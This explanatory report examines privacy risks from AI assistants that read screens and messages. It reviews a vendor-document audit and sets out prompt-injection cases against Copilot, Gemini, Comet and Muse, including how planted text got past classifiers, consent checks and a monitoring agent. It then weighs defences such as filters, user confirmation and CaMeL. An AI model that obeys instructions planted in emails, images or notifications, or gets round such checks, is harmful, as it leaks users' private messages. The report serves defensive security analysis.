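A state can work through any of the other actors. *Signal's president warns AI agents are a threat to the internet's security* (Nolan, 2025) names spy agencies and criminals as likely to exploit agents, and quotes Whittaker's view that an agent's access to Signal messages "is an attack vector". Police have already exploited a similar kind of access without AI. According to Schneier on Security's *Entries Tagged "Signal"*, Germany's Customs Office has linked a police-controlled computer to suspects' messaging accounts, using the function that lets people read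 their chats on a laptop, so the police received the messages without breaking the encryption. Like that function, an assistant is a convenience with access to readable messages, and some governments may also be able to order its provider to change it.

### What the companies' documents establish

Chung and Badhe mainly set out to check how far the companies' safeguards deal with such people. Both work at Google, and they assessed its software alongside Apple's and Microsoft's. They relied on public documents and ran no tests on devices. They say they used no confidential information and do not speak for Google.

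They look for six kinds of privacy failure, which Ben could meet in a single task. Suppose he asks an assistant to arrange a dinner with colleagues using his work calendar. If it also searches his chats with Ana, that is access expansion. If something in those chats influences an email to his boss, the assistant has collapsed two contexts that Ben keeps apart. If it works out that a guest is ill from a clinic's address and two cancelled evenings, though nobody had written this, that is inference amplification. Keeping that conclusion after the dinner would be persistence, and putting it in the invitation would be actionable disclosure. Governance drift would be an update that lets the assistant read or keep more than it did when reviewers approved it.

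The audit scores each product on five dimensions, from 0 to 3. A 0 requires positive evidence that a safeguard is missing. A 1 means there is a general policy or broad control, and a 2 means there is a documented control specific to the feature. A 3 means the company enforces the control and has evidence from tests, including repeat tests after updates. If the documents are not enough to decide, the score is "undetermined".

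| | Apple's on-device model interface | Apple's Private Cloud Compute | Android's on-device Gemini Nano interface | Microsoft Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on the data it uses | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Separation of contexts and limits on inference | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Memory and retention | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Control of tools and of data sent elsewhere | Undetermined | Undetermined | Undetermined | Undetermined |
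| Accountability and control of changes | Undetermined | 1 | Undetermined | 1 |

None of the twenty scores is a 0 or a 3. This is weak evidence about the products, because public documents rarely prove that a safeguard is absent and cannot replace the tests that a 3 requires. The undetermined row is more informative, because for all four products the documents do not show whether the software adequately notifies users when it calls a tool or sends data elsewhere, which is when a message could leave the device.

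Equal scores can also reflect quite different protection. Private Cloud Compute and Recall have identical scores, but Apple got its 2 for retention by specifying that it does not keep requests, while Microsoft got its 2 by documenting what Recall keeps and for how long. Chung and Badhe therefore warn against using the scores to rank products.

The audit also covers less than its list of companies suggests. Except for Recall, the systems in the table are components, not assistants that people use. The Android column covers a model interface on the phone, not the Gemini app that uploads the screen. Siri AI has no score. The audit leaves out Private AI Compute, Google's private cloud, and acknowledges that this limits comparisons between companies.

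As a check, one author and a Google colleague separately scored four products and agreed on 19 of 20 items. Twelve of those items were on dimensions where every product got the same result, so the authors do not treat the agreement as proof of reliability. The two disagreed only on accountability for Google's own software, which the author scored 1 and the colleague marked undetermined. The final table uses the colleague's answer. This is mildly reassuring about bias, but an outside assessor would have been better.

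The most useful part of the paper may be the tests it proposes for others to run. In one, the tester puts a marker word in personal mail, asks the assistant to use only work messages, and checks whether the word affects the answer. In another, the tester deletes a note and looks for traces in every store that might hold something derived from it. Until someone runs such tests on Siri AI or Gemini, the documents show only what the companies have committed to.

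### The other person's device

Ana's own settings hardly protect her from an adversary who goes through Ben's phone. Signal's help page *Screen Security* tells users that the app's screenshot-blocking setting works only on their own device. If Ben turns the setting off, he could expose his contacts' messages as well as his own, Whittaker warns.

The problem grows with the size of the conversation. Suppose Ana writes to a group with ten other members, and each of them has a 5% chance of having a screen-reading assistant on. The chance that none of them does is 0.95^10, or about 60%. The chance that at least one does is therefore:

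1 − 0.95^10 ≈ 40%

If the chance for each member is 20%, the result is 1 − 0.8^10, or about 89%. The 5% and 20% figures are illustrative, not estimates of how many people use these assistants.

The formula assumes that the members choose independently, but colleagues who get the same laptop from their employer don't. If all ten always made the same choice, the chance at 5% adoption would stay at 5%, but whenever one device had an assistant on, all ten would. A company can also change many people's settings at once. According to CircleID's *AI Agents and the End of Endpoint Privacy*, Google gave Gemini access to WhatsApp on Android by default in July 2025, and many users learnt of it only from an email.

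An assistant that is on may not capture a given message, particularly if it looks at the screen only on request. If it has a one in ten chance of capturing any particular message, each member has a 0.5% chance of exposing that message, and the chance that someone in the group exposes it drops from 40% to about 5%. Over a long conversation, however, the chance that somebody's assistant captures at least one message rises back towards 40%.

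These figures describe accidental exposure. An adversary targeting this group can look for its least protected member and needs to compromise only that person.

### Is any of this new?

A reasonable objection is that these risks are older than AI assistants. Operating systems have always drawn every message on the screen, so Apple, Google and Microsoft could have read them. Malware could take screenshots before Recall existed, and so could an untrustworthy friend. Freedom of the Press Foundation writes that the problem "has always been there", though it accepts that AI amplifies the risk.

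The objection is largely right about the most powerful adversaries. Chung and Badhe call the provider "semi-trusted", meaning they expect careless defaults or excessive data retention but not deliberate theft of everything. They exclude a fully malicious provider because, even without an assistant, it could read local files, ship a hostile update and forge what it shows the user.

But an operating system that can read everything is different from a product that routinely does. Windows ordinarily replaces one screen image with the next, but Recall keeps them, which is why Signal began blocking Recall's screenshots in 2025. Apple's new Siri also needs mail, photographs and messages that, according to Scientific American, the company spent years walling off. This distinction matters most for continuous recorders and less for assistants that look at the screen only when someone asks.

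If an assistant saves a history, even a brief malware infection can expose messages from before it began, as with Recall. A partner or a forensic examiner could also read those messages long after the conversation. The OpenClaw theft is evidence that criminals' existing tools already collect such files without having been designed to.

Planted instructions differ most clearly from older threats. Ten years ago, a stranger who emailed someone could not make that person's phone search its messages without hacking the phone or tricking its owner. If an assistant reads the email and can also open the messages, instructions in the email may affect what it does with the messages. Cryptography Engineering argues that privacy then depends on the assistant's "discretion and judgement", and no longer on the design of the hardware.

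Processing screens on a remote server increases the number of people who could look at them. It probably also makes secret copying harder for experts to notice, because an extra upload attracts less attention when phones routinely send screens to a server to answer questions.

The objection is therefore decisive only for someone who mainly fears a hostile operating system maker, and that person gains little by avoiding assistants. For someone who worries more about a thief or an email from a stranger, avoiding assistants removes a real risk, provided the people they write to avoid them too.

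## How can hidden instructions make an assistant leak data?

When Ben asks his assistant to summarise an email, the software joins his request, the email and the company's standing instructions into one sequence of tokens, the short pieces of text that a model processes. The model bases its reply on the whole sequence, so instructions in a stranger's email can change what the assistant does. Developers can add labels that mark where the email starts and ends, but the labels are also text, so they influence the model but can't guarantee that it will ignore instructions in the email.

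Most software doesn't have this problem. An email program, for example, displays a message but doesn't follow instructions in it. The programmer Simon Willison named prompt injection after SQL injection, an older attack in which text typed into a website's form runs as a command to its database. Programmers can prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the typed text to the database separately. Willison wrote in June 2025 that nobody knew how to stop prompt injection with complete reliability, and cases since then suggest this is still true.

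Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, argues that these models are useful because they follow instructions written in ordinary language, but that they also follow instructions from people other than the user. Developers cannot simply train a model to ignore every instruction it finds in a document, because users often want it to act on one. If Ana asks Ben to meet her at the clinic on Friday and Ben tells his assistant to put whatever she needs in his calendar, the assistant has to act on her message, and an attacker's message arrives in the same form.

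A model may also ignore a planted instruction once and follow the same one the next time. An attacker can keep rewording the instruction, so a company that has tested many wordings cannot be sure the model will ignore the next one.

Willison distinguishes prompt injection from jailbreaking, in which users try to get a model to say something its developer has forbidden. He thinks developers who confuse the two dismiss prompt injection because they assume it only leads to embarrassing answers. In a prompt injection the user is the victim, and may only have asked for a summary.

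### Three conditions for a leak

Willison argues that data theft becomes easy when an assistant has access to private data, exposure to content that an attacker can influence, and a way to communicate with the outside world. He calls this combination the lethal trifecta. If any of the three is missing, the attacker cannot collect the data, so an assistant that follows a planted instruction does not always leak anything.

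A screen-reading assistant can meet the first two conditions with a single screenshot. Suppose Ben asks his assistant about a group chat. The screenshot contains Ana's private messages, and it may also contain a message from a member Ben has never met or a notification from an unknown number. An email assistant usually has to look up the private material and the attacker's message, but a screen often shows both at once.

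An assistant may have access to private data even if the screen shows none. Tenable, a security company, notes that ChatGPT's memory is on by default and that the software adds remembered facts about the user to the model's standing instructions. The model therefore has those facts even when the user only wants help with a web page.

The third condition, a way to get data out, is easy to overlook. An assistant that sends messages meets it, but so does one that can open a web page or load an image, because a web address can include data and the server's owner sees every address requested from it. Even a link in the assistant's reply is enough if the user taps it. An assistant that could only display plain text would give an attacker hardly any way to collect what it had read, although planted text could still make its answers false.

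The conditions apply to data theft, not to every kind of harm. For example, a planted instruction can make the assistant delete a calendar entry without any data leaving the account. Even when the conditions are met, a leak is not certain, because the model has to follow the instruction and the company's filters have to miss it.

### EchoLeak and the calendar invitations

Willison lists fourteen leaks of this kind between April 2023 and February 2025, in products including ChatGPT, Google Bard, Slack and Anthropic's Claude app for iPhones. The companies fixed almost all of them promptly, usually by closing the route the data had taken. That stops the theft, but the model is still as likely to follow planted text, so any other route the company overlooks or adds later can allow another leak.

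EchoLeak was a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in Microsoft's office software. Aim Labs reported it to Microsoft in January 2025, Microsoft finished the patch in May, and Aim Labs published its findings on 11 June. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*, a single email let an attacker take any data in Copilot's context, meaning whatever the assistant had gathered to answer a question. Copilot looks up emails and documents that seem relevant and adds them to the model's input, so the attacker's email could end up beside a company's confidential files.

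The victim did not have to click on anything, and the researchers called EchoLeak the first zero-click vulnerability in an AI product. *EchoLeak*, a George Washington University case study by Reddy and Gujral, describes how the email evaded the classifier that Microsoft used to detect injected instructions, and how the attack then bypassed the feature that removes links from Copilot's answers.

Reddy and Gujral call this a "real-world" exploit, meaning that it affected a product in commercial use, not that criminals used it. Microsoft says that no attacker reached sensitive user data, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft Copilot's own default configuration exposed users*. As that title indicates, customers were at risk under the default settings.

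In *Invitation Is All You Need!*, published in August 2025, Ben Nassi, Stav Cohen and Or Yair tested Google's Gemini assistants by planting instructions in calendar invitations, emails and shared files. When the user asked an ordinary question, such as what was on that week, Gemini read the planted text along with the real entries. In one demonstration, Gemini opened a web address containing the titles of six of the user's meetings, which sent them to a server that logged the request. In another, it did the same with the subject line of an email. Others revealed the user's approximate location and started a Zoom call that streamed live video.

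Google had a safeguard that should have limited this. Gemini gives calendar, email and home-appliance tasks to separate agents, each with its own private context, and only a central model, the orchestrator, may start another agent. But each agent passes its answer to the orchestrator, so the planted text reached the orchestrator in the calendar agent's answer. The instruction took effect when the user next replied and the orchestrator started a different agent.

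The researchers rated ten of their fourteen scenarios as high risk or worse. They took one scenario, disinformation, from someone else's earlier demonstration, and they describe another, a worm that spreads by email, as something attackers could build. The ratings largely reflect how easy the attacks were. An attacker needed a laptop, the victim's email address and less than a day of preparation. The ratings do not measure how many people were attempting such attacks, and an invitation from a stranger might never reach the calendar if the user had chosen strict settings.

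The team tested only its own accounts and reported the results to Google on 22 February 2025. Google asked for 90 days to deal with them. In a statement for the paper, Google said that before the paper came out it had added more requests for user confirmation, stricter handling of web addresses and classifiers that look for injected instructions. Google also called the techniques "theoretical", which understates them, since the researchers had filmed them working on its live products.

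### AI browsers and text hidden in images

AI browsers have an assistant that reads web pages and can act in any account where the user is signed in. In August 2025, Brave, a browser company, disclosed a flaw in Comet, Perplexity's AI browser. When a user asked for a summary of a page, Comet gave part of the page to its model without distinguishing it from the user's request. An attacker could therefore use text on the page to gain access to the user's emails. Willison (2025), in *Agentic Browser Security*, described the security holes Brave had found as serious. Chaikin and Sahib's *Agentic Browser Security* explains that Brave was building a similar agent for its own browser, so the company understood the problem but also stood to gain from a rival's embarrassment.

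Brave's next disclosure, Chaikin and Sahib's *Unseeable prompt injections in screenshots*, describes an attack on a Comet feature that lets users take a screenshot of a website and ask about it. The planted instructions were text in an image, too faint for a person to notice. Comet's software extracted the text and passed it to the model with the user's question, and the model could then misuse the browser's tools. Checks designed for ordinary text on a page did not catch the hidden instructions.

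Chaikin found the flaw and reported it to Perplexity on 1 October 2025, and Brave published the details on 21 October. Chaikin and Sahib do not report a fix or any attack on a real user. They could not tell exactly how Comet read the image, because Comet's code is not public.

The same post describes a flaw in Fellou, another AI browser, which sent a page's content to its model as soon as the user asked it to open the page, even if the user didn't ask for a summary. Brave had reported this on 20 August. Brave also found an injection flaw in a third browser, Opera Neon, and delayed publishing the details at the company's request.

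A browser's same-origin policy normally prevents one website from reading what the user sees on another. Chaikin and Sahib point out that the policy no longer helps, because the assistant has the user's own access to every site. Isolation between phone apps fails in the same way if an assistant can read them all.

When OpenAI introduced its AI browser, Atlas, in October 2025, its security chief, Dane Stuckey, named prompt injection as an emerging risk. In a statement that Willison quoted with comments, Stuckey said attackers might try to make the agent fetch and leak private data from a user's email. *Grok Cryptographic Context Injection Could Leak Chat History*, from the security vendor Gridinsoft, describes a related flaw in xAI's chatbot. If a user asked Grok to analyse a hostile page, the page could expose what was in that conversation. Gridinsoft advises users not to assume that the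 flaw also exposed their other chats.

### Notifications on Android

Yair, who wrote the calendar study with two others, works at the security company SafeBreach. After Google strengthened Gemini, he looked for another way to attack it and found one in the notifications that Gemini reads on Android, which any messaging app can produce. SafeBreach's *Gemini’s Secret Affair* (2026) shows that a text message to the phone could therefore carry planted instructions.

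End-to-end encryption does not stop this attack, because it delivers the attacker's message intact, just as it would deliver Ana's. It also prevents the messaging service from checking the text for planted instructions in transit, so any check has to happen on the phone or in the assistant.

Google had changed Gemini so that a user saying something like "thanks" would no longer trigger a planted instruction. Yair inferred that Gemini now checked whether a "yes" made sense as permission by comparing the user's reply with its own last question. He got around this check by making Gemini ask for permission without the user noticing. When the user answered a harmless question, Gemini treated the answer as agreement to something else.

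With that, Yair got the assistant to open windows and stream live video from the phone. He could also make Gemini announce an invented message as if it came from one of the user's real contacts, which would be hard for a driver to detect. He saved a false fact in Gemini's long-term memory, which applies to the whole Google account and so affects the user's other devices. He also set up a daily task for Gemini to read the user's recent messages.

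Yair did not show those messages leaving the phone. By then, Gemini checked web addresses against a list of safe sites and seemed to refuse even a safe address if it had extra data attached. Yair bypassed the check to start the video call, but refusing addresses with attached data blocks an obvious way to steal text.

SafeBreach reported the flaws to Google on 17 August 2025. Google confirmed on 14 November that improvements to its classifier had stopped the attacks, and SafeBreach published its findings on 3 June 2026. The Hacker News (2026) found no evidence that anyone had used the technique in a real attack. Yair still considers the design flawed because one model receives both background instructions and outside text.

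### Muse and ChatGPT in late 2026

Meta's Muse has a defence aimed at the third condition. The main agent works inside an isolated virtual machine, a simulated computer in Meta's cloud, and a second agent called Sentinel monitors what it sends out. Mathrubhumi, an Indian news outlet, reported that prompt injections had occasionally got past Muse's guardrails in pre-launch tests. *How We Built Safety Into Muse* (Sheasha, 2026), Meta's own account of the design, was meant to help users judge "how — and how much — you can trust it in practice".

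Within three months, researchers at NebuSec had found a chain of flaws that let one malicious web page expose users' private chats. The case became public on 24 November 2026 and was covered in *Meta Muse can be hacked to access user private chats* (Fadilpašić, 2026) and *ИИ больше нельзя верить* ("AI can no longer be trusted"; Antipov, 2026). Antipov reports that the page made Muse rewrite its own memories and that Sentinel raised no alarm while the chats were sent to a server. If so, the failure is more worrying than an ordinary missed filter, because Sentinel was meant to work even after the main agent had gone wrong. It is unconfirmed whether Meta has fixed the whole chain.

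An earlier Muse flaw may have had a different cause. An outside researcher reported it through Meta's bug bounty programme, which pays people who find vulnerabilities. The flaw could have let an attacker into a user's virtual machine, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Meta Bolsters Muse Safety Warning After Security Vulnerability Found* (2026), a Reuters story from September. An ordinary software bug could do that without planted instructions, so the case is poor evidence about prompt injection.

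The same caution applies to a flaw in ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode, a setting with extra protections. TechRadar reported on 6 November 2026, in *AI security controls are only as strong as the wider application environment*, that researchers had bypassed the mode and reached a user's entire chat history, and that OpenAI had then patched the flaw. The weakness seems to have been at least partly in the app around the model. Even when a product restricts its model sensibly, the software that displays the answers can leak data.

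There appears to be no published injection case against Siri AI or Dots, OpenAI's personal agents. Neither has been in wide use for long, and researchers often wait for a fix before they publish. SafeBreach published its findings on Gemini almost ten months after reporting them.

### Demonstrations and real attacks

The table covers the main cases in which researchers described how planted text reached an assistant.

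| Case | Where the planted text was | What it put at risk | Evidence of a real attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak, Microsoft 365 Copilot (June 2025) | Email | Any data Copilot had gathered | None, according to Microsoft |
| Gemini (August 2025) | Calendar invitations, emails, shared files | Meeting titles, email subjects, location, live video | None in the study, which used only the researchers' accounts |
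| Comet (August 2025) | Web page | Emails | Unconfirmed |
| Comet (October 2025) | Image on the screen | Accounts where the user was signed in | None reported by Brave |
| Gemini on Android (June 2026) | Message notifications | Location, live video, the assistant's memory | None found |
| Muse (November 2026) | Web page | Private chats | Unconfirmed |

All six come from security researchers, who generally told the company before the public. They prove that the attacks worked on products people were using, not just on laboratory models, but they do not establish that anyone has lost private messages this way.

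The lack of known victims is only mildly reassuring, because a successful leak can look like an ordinary web request and the user may see a normal answer. The company that runs the assistant is best placed to find traces, but it has reasons to prefer finding none. Still, these attacks needed little equipment, and somebody would probably have noticed if criminals had used them on a large scale. *Invitation Is All You Need!* lists the rarity of real attacks among the reasons the industry has underestimated the risk. That rarity is a fair reason to doubt that many people have been harmed so far, but it is weak evidence of what will happen as more people let assistants act for them.

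### From emails to screens

Only the October 2025 Comet case started with a screenshot, and that screenshot showed a web page. Neither Brave nor SafeBreach describes stealing an encrypted conversation from a screen. Concern about screen-reading assistants therefore rests partly on how well the evidence from emails and web pages applies to them.

Assistants that read screenshots have the same central weakness. Once software has turned a screenshot into text or another form the model can process, the model still has difficulty telling whose instructions it contains. The Comet case confirms this for at least one product.

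Planted text is harder to get in front of the assistant in one respect if it captures the screen only on request, because the text has to be on display at that moment. In EchoLeak, the attacker's email could wait in the mailbox until Copilot looked it up. The need for the text to be on display protects Ben less if his assistant records continuously, or if it opens apps and works through their screens by itself.

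A screenshot leaves out some hidden instructions, such as text in an email's code that the software never displays. But the Comet image shows that a person can overlook text that is on the display. Android's assistant also receives the text and structure of the window, so it may get words that a screenshot would leave out.

How an assistant can leak data depends on the product. Copilot loaded images, Comet had a browser's tools, and Gemini could open web addresses. A screen-reading assistant that only explains what is on the display may have no way to send data out, whereas one that can send messages or fill in forms has several. Yair's attack worked because the user gave consent without knowing it. The most important facts about a new assistant are therefore what it can do without the user's approval and whether users will understand what they are approving.

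A fix for one type of input often doesn't protect an assistant against attacks through another. After Google had dealt with the calendar attack, Yair found that attackers could do much of the same damage through notifications. A company that has secured its assistant against malicious emails still has to test it against malicious images, notifications and chat messages.

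## How well do defences against hidden instructions work?

Testing an assistant against each type of input helps, but the model may still follow the next planted instruction it reads. Developers can also train the model to ignore instructions in the content it reads, run filters that look for such instructions, ask the user to confirm actions, or design the assistant so that a misled model can do little harm. Training and filters make attacks less likely to succeed, while confirmation and design limits reduce the damage when one does.

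### What a success rate means

Developers usually measure training and filters by the attack success rate, the share of attempts in which the model did what the planted text asked. A low rate can give a false impression, because an attacker seldom has to stop after one attempt. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 100 succeeds is:

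1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 63%

If each hidden instruction has a 1% chance of working, an attacker who makes 100 independent attempts has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. A defence that cuts the success rate to 0.1% per attempt lowers that chance to about 10%, but it rises back to 63% if the attacker makes 1,000 attempts.

Attempts are not fully independent, because some tasks resist every attempt and others fail quickly. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, strong attacks on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 in a benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% within ten attempts and 63% within 100. If the attempts were independent, the last two figures would be 38% and 99%. Assuming independence therefore overstates the risk from many attempts, but the risk still rises steeply.

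In February 2026, VentureBeat reported a similar rise in attack success with repeated attempts against Opus 4.6. When the model worked in a graphical interface, with windows and buttons, attackers succeeded 17.8% of the time with one attempt and 78.6% of the time within 200 attempts. Anthropic's safeguards lowered the 200-attempt figure to 57.1%.

An attacker can also spread the attempts over many people. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 (September 2026) gives the example of one email sent to a thousand inboxes, where it reaches every agent that summarises them. At a success rate of 0.1%, that email would mislead about one assistant. Real success rates may differ from those in tests, however. Anthropic notes that real attackers usually don't know how the target's assistant is set up, and that each attempt increases their risk of detection.

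Defences that do well against a fixed set of known attacks have generally done much worse against attackers who adapt to them. A success rate therefore means little unless we know how many attempts the attacker made and how far they adapted.

### Training the model to ignore embedded instructions

In this kind of training, developers show the model content with planted instructions and reward it for continuing the user's task. eWeek's *OpenAI Steps Up Security as ChatGPT Atlas Faces Ongoing Prompt Injection Threats* (2025) reports that OpenAI did this for its Atlas browser in December 2025, after its testers found a new class of attacks. Developers can also mark outside text more clearly, which Microsoft found makes injection harder.

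Newer models resist hidden instructions better. Gray Swan runs a benchmark with the UK's AI Security Institute, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and several AI companies. The version in Anthropic's September card has 37 scenarios and 1,804 attacks from public competitions. Attacks succeeded against Fable 5.1 on 0.1% of single attempts and 1.0% of the time within 15 attempts. For the best model from another company, Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash, the rate within 15 attempts was 9.2%, and for most others it was between 24% and 53%.

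Anthropic chose which results to publish, and it left out models that recent competitions had targeted because attackers had tailored their attacks to them. That is reasonable, but it means that none of these attacks were tailored to the models in the comparison. The benchmark also keeps changing. In July, The Decoder reported an attack success rate of 2.0% within 15 attempts for Claude Opus 5. In September, the rate for the same model was 4.8% on a version with nine more scenarios and 670 more attacks.

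AI agents are still most vulnerable when they work through a graphical interface. Within 15 attempts, attackers misled Fable 5.1 in 4.1% of cases on a graphical interface, 0.3% in coding and none where the model used tools through a text interface. Researchers have built several benchmarks for instructions that appear on the screen, including VPI-Bench, an early one. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) cites two others, OS-Harm and WASP, as showing that attacks on such agents can steal data and run an attacker's code.

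Anthropic also ran tests with more persistent attackers. All the results in this table are for Fable 5.1.

| Where the model worked | Attempts | Did the attacker adapt? | Success without injection filters | Success with injection filters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graphical interface | 200 in each of 14 scenarios | Yes, to the test scenarios | 0.07% of attempts; 2 of 14 scenarios | 0.07%; 2 of 14 |
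| Browser | 10 in each of 110 scenarios | No, the attacks came from tests on the older Opus 4.7 | 2.64%; 10 of 110 | 0%; 0 of 110 |
| Coding | 200 in each of 40 scenarios | Yes, to the test scenarios | 9.26%; 31 of 40 | 2.05%; 18 of 40 |
| Coding, stronger attacker | 200 in each of 40 scenarios | Yes, to the test scenarios | 56.87%; 38 of 40 | 12.80%; 36 of 40 |

Even the adaptive attackers were not fully adapted to the models they were tested on. Gray Swan trained its coding attacker against earlier Claude models and then ran it unchanged against the new one. However, the attacker had trained on the same scenarios used in the test, which a criminal could not do.

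The graphical-interface result is a large improvement on Opus 4.6, but it rests on only 14 scenarios and two successes in 2,800 attempts. It is also no longer the latest, because Anthropic released Fable 5.2 in November with a new system card that includes a section on prompt injection (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Fable and Mythos 5.2*).

Training also has drawbacks, though they are harder to measure. A model that ignores every embedded instruction can't help when Ben wants it to act on what Ana wrote. Resistance can also depend on how long the model reasons before it acts, and longer reasoning makes it slower. On the graphical interface, attacks on Opus 5 succeeded in 3.57% of attempts without extended reasoning and 0.18% with it.

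More capable models do not always resist hidden instructions better. In the browser test without filters, attackers succeeded on 0.28% of attempts against Claude Sonnet 5, a smaller model, and on 6.04% against Fable 5. Training changes how likely a model is to follow these instructions, and nobody can infer the size of that effect from the model's general ability.

### Filters that look for instructions

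A filter is a separate program, usually another AI model, that checks incoming content before the main model acts on it or checks an action before the assistant carries it out. Anthropic combines both in a setting it calls auto mode, so an attack has to get past two checks.

Filters worked well in the browser test. Without them, 29 of 1,100 attempts against Fable 5.1 succeeded, and with auto mode none did. Because the test covered only 110 scenarios, attacks could still succeed in up to about 2.7% of similar ones, at 95% confidence. In July, after no attack succeeded in a test of 129 scenarios, The Decoder asked in a headline whether Opus 5 had solved the problem for browsers. In the September test without filters, attackers misled Opus 5 in 7 of 110 scenarios.

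Filters cut the stronger coding attacker's success rate from 56.87% of attempts to 12.80%, but they gave little protection against repeated attempts. With 200 attempts per scenario, the attacker still succeeded at least once in 36 of the 40 scenarios, compared with 38 without filters.

Lang (2026), in *OpenAI Reveals How ChatGPT Now Fights Prompt Injection Attacks*, reported OpenAI's figure that sophisticated attempts succeeded about half the time before they triggered the company's countermeasures. A successful attempt did not necessarily end in stolen data, and the figure cannot be compared with rates from a set number of attempts per scenario.

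A filter also blocks some legitimate work. Foerster and colleagues used two AI models to look for deceptive advertisements on the screen. The models missed other attacks when they looked only for a narrow type, and interfered with many harmless tasks when they looked more broadly. A screen-reading assistant with such a filter might refuse to summarise a chat because a friend had written "ignore my last message".

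A safeguard against misuse by the user can also make a product easier for outsiders to manipulate. Fable 5.1 has a filter that stops it from helping hackers. When the filter triggers, an older model, Opus 4.8, answers instead. In the test with the stronger coding attacker, Opus 4.8 answered about 64% of requests, and every successful attack came through it. None of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered led to a successful attack. Anthropic says it is working on the problem.

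Filters fail mainly when attackers find wording the filters don't recognise, as the EchoLeak researchers did with Microsoft's. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, technical director for platforms research at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), is especially wary of filters that block known bad phrases. He advises organisations to beware of any product that claims to "stop" prompt injection and to prefer suppliers who can explain how theirs reduces it.

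### Asking the user to confirm

An assistant can pause before a risky action, such as sending a message, and wait for the user's approval. This has an advantage over a filter because the user knows whether they wanted to send their medical history to a stranger. The check is strongest if ordinary software shows the real recipient and the full text, because planted instructions can influence a question written by the model.

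No one appears to have published how often users catch a malicious request when asked to approve it. Companies report in detail how often attackers mislead their models, but not how often people press "Allow" without reading. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), a set of design guidelines, mentions a user "blindly confirming" a warning as one way a well-designed agent can fail. In SafeBreach's attack on Gemini, the user did not know there was anything to confirm.

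Each question also makes the assistant less convenient. Meta expects the method to fit badly with agents that work in the background, where an approval step may be disruptive or ineffective. Ben could reasonably approve one calendar entry, but an agent working through forty screens on a virtual phone would either interrupt him constantly or ask for approval so broad that it would cover almost anything.

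Companies are therefore handing some of these approvals to software. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, now defaults to auto mode, which filters actions. Meta wrote in 2025 that it would research agents that supervise other agents. Its Muse later included one, Sentinel, which Antipov says missed the leak of private chats. Replacing a tired human with a model brings back the weakness that human confirmation was meant to cover.

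### Limiting what a misled model can do

The remaining approach assumes that the model will sometimes follow planted text and restricts what the agent can then do. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, calls such methods execution-level defences. They generally leave the model and its prompt unchanged and control the agent's actions through its tools.

Meta's Agents Rule of Two is the simplest version. An agent can have three properties:

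- It processes untrustworthy inputs.
- It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change things or communicate externally.

Under the rule, an agent should have no more than two of these in one session. If a task requires all three, a person or some other reliable check has to approve what the agent does. Meta based the rule partly on Willison's lethal trifecta, but widened the last condition to cover actions that change something, such as deleting a file.

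Meta gives the example of an email assistant that receives a malicious message. The developer could let the assistant read only messages from trusted senders, or keep it away from private data, though that is hardly possible when its job is to read an inbox. The developer could also let it read everything but write to untrusted recipients only after a person has checked the draft.

A single screenshot can give Ben's screen-reading assistant the first two properties, so it could follow the rule by only explaining the screen. If it can also send messages or open web addresses, it needs supervision. Restricting it to trusted senders would not work well, because a screenshot captures whatever is on the display.

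Under Meta's rule, an agent may also switch from one pair of properties to another during a session, for example by browsing the web first and then losing its connection before it opens private files. Meta gives no measurements for the rule and says it doesn't protect against other problems, such as an assistant repeating false information. The rule helps a developer see when a design is dangerous, but it gives no method for building a useful assistant that needs all three properties. Muse has all three when it reads web pages, keeps private chats and can send data out, so it depends on supervision.

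### How CaMeL separates the plan from the data

CaMeL, a design that researchers at Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich published in 2025, tries to allow all three properties safely. According to *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025), a privileged model plans, a quarantined model reads untrusted data without access to tools, and an ordinary software interpreter carries out the plan and checks each action against security policies.

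Suppose Ben has a group chat open. Ana has written in it that dinner is on Friday at eight, at a restaurant called Luca. Another member, whom Ben has never met, has posted a message telling AI assistants to forward Ben's recent conversations to an outside address. Ben says, "Add the dinner in this chat to my calendar." An assistant built like CaMeL would handle this as follows.

1. The planning model receives Ben's sentence and a description of the available tools, but not the chat. It writes a short program that reads the chat, finds the date, time and place of the dinner, and creates a calendar entry with them.
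2. The interpreter runs the program. It fetches the text of the chat and records that this text came from the chat, so it is untrusted.
3. The interpreter gives the text to the quarantined model and asks only for the date, time and place. The model returns "Friday, 20:00, Luca", and the interpreter attaches the same record of origin to these values.
4. Before it creates the entry, the interpreter checks the policy for the calendar. An entry that only Ben can see may contain details from a chat, so the policy allows it.
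5. The interpreter creates the entry.

The stranger's message reaches only the quarantined model. That model might well try to follow it, but it has no tool for sending anything, and the program contains no step that forwards conversations. The planning model can't add such a step, because it never receives the message. An ordinary assistant would have read Ben's request and the stranger's message together and then chosen its next action.

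The record of origin matters when the plan itself lets data out. If Ben adds "and invite everyone who's coming", the program has to take the guests' addresses from the chat, and the stranger may have posted one. Inviting guests is a legitimate step in this plan, so separating planning from reading does not stop the program from inviting that address. But the interpreter has recorded that the addresses came from untrusted text, so a policy could make it refuse, or ask Ben about any guest who is not in his contacts.

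A sandbox, which restricts a program's access to the rest of the system, cannot make this distinction. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out that if the sandbox lets an agent send email, planted text can still get the agent to put private data in a plausible message. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) similarly tells companies that a valid login does not establish which actions an agent may take.

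CaMeL prevents a message from adding actions to the plan, but the message can still contain false information. If the stranger writes that the dinner has moved to Saturday, the quarantined model may return Saturday as the date, and Ben will turn up on the wrong day. The false entry stays in his calendar, where another assistant may read it later.

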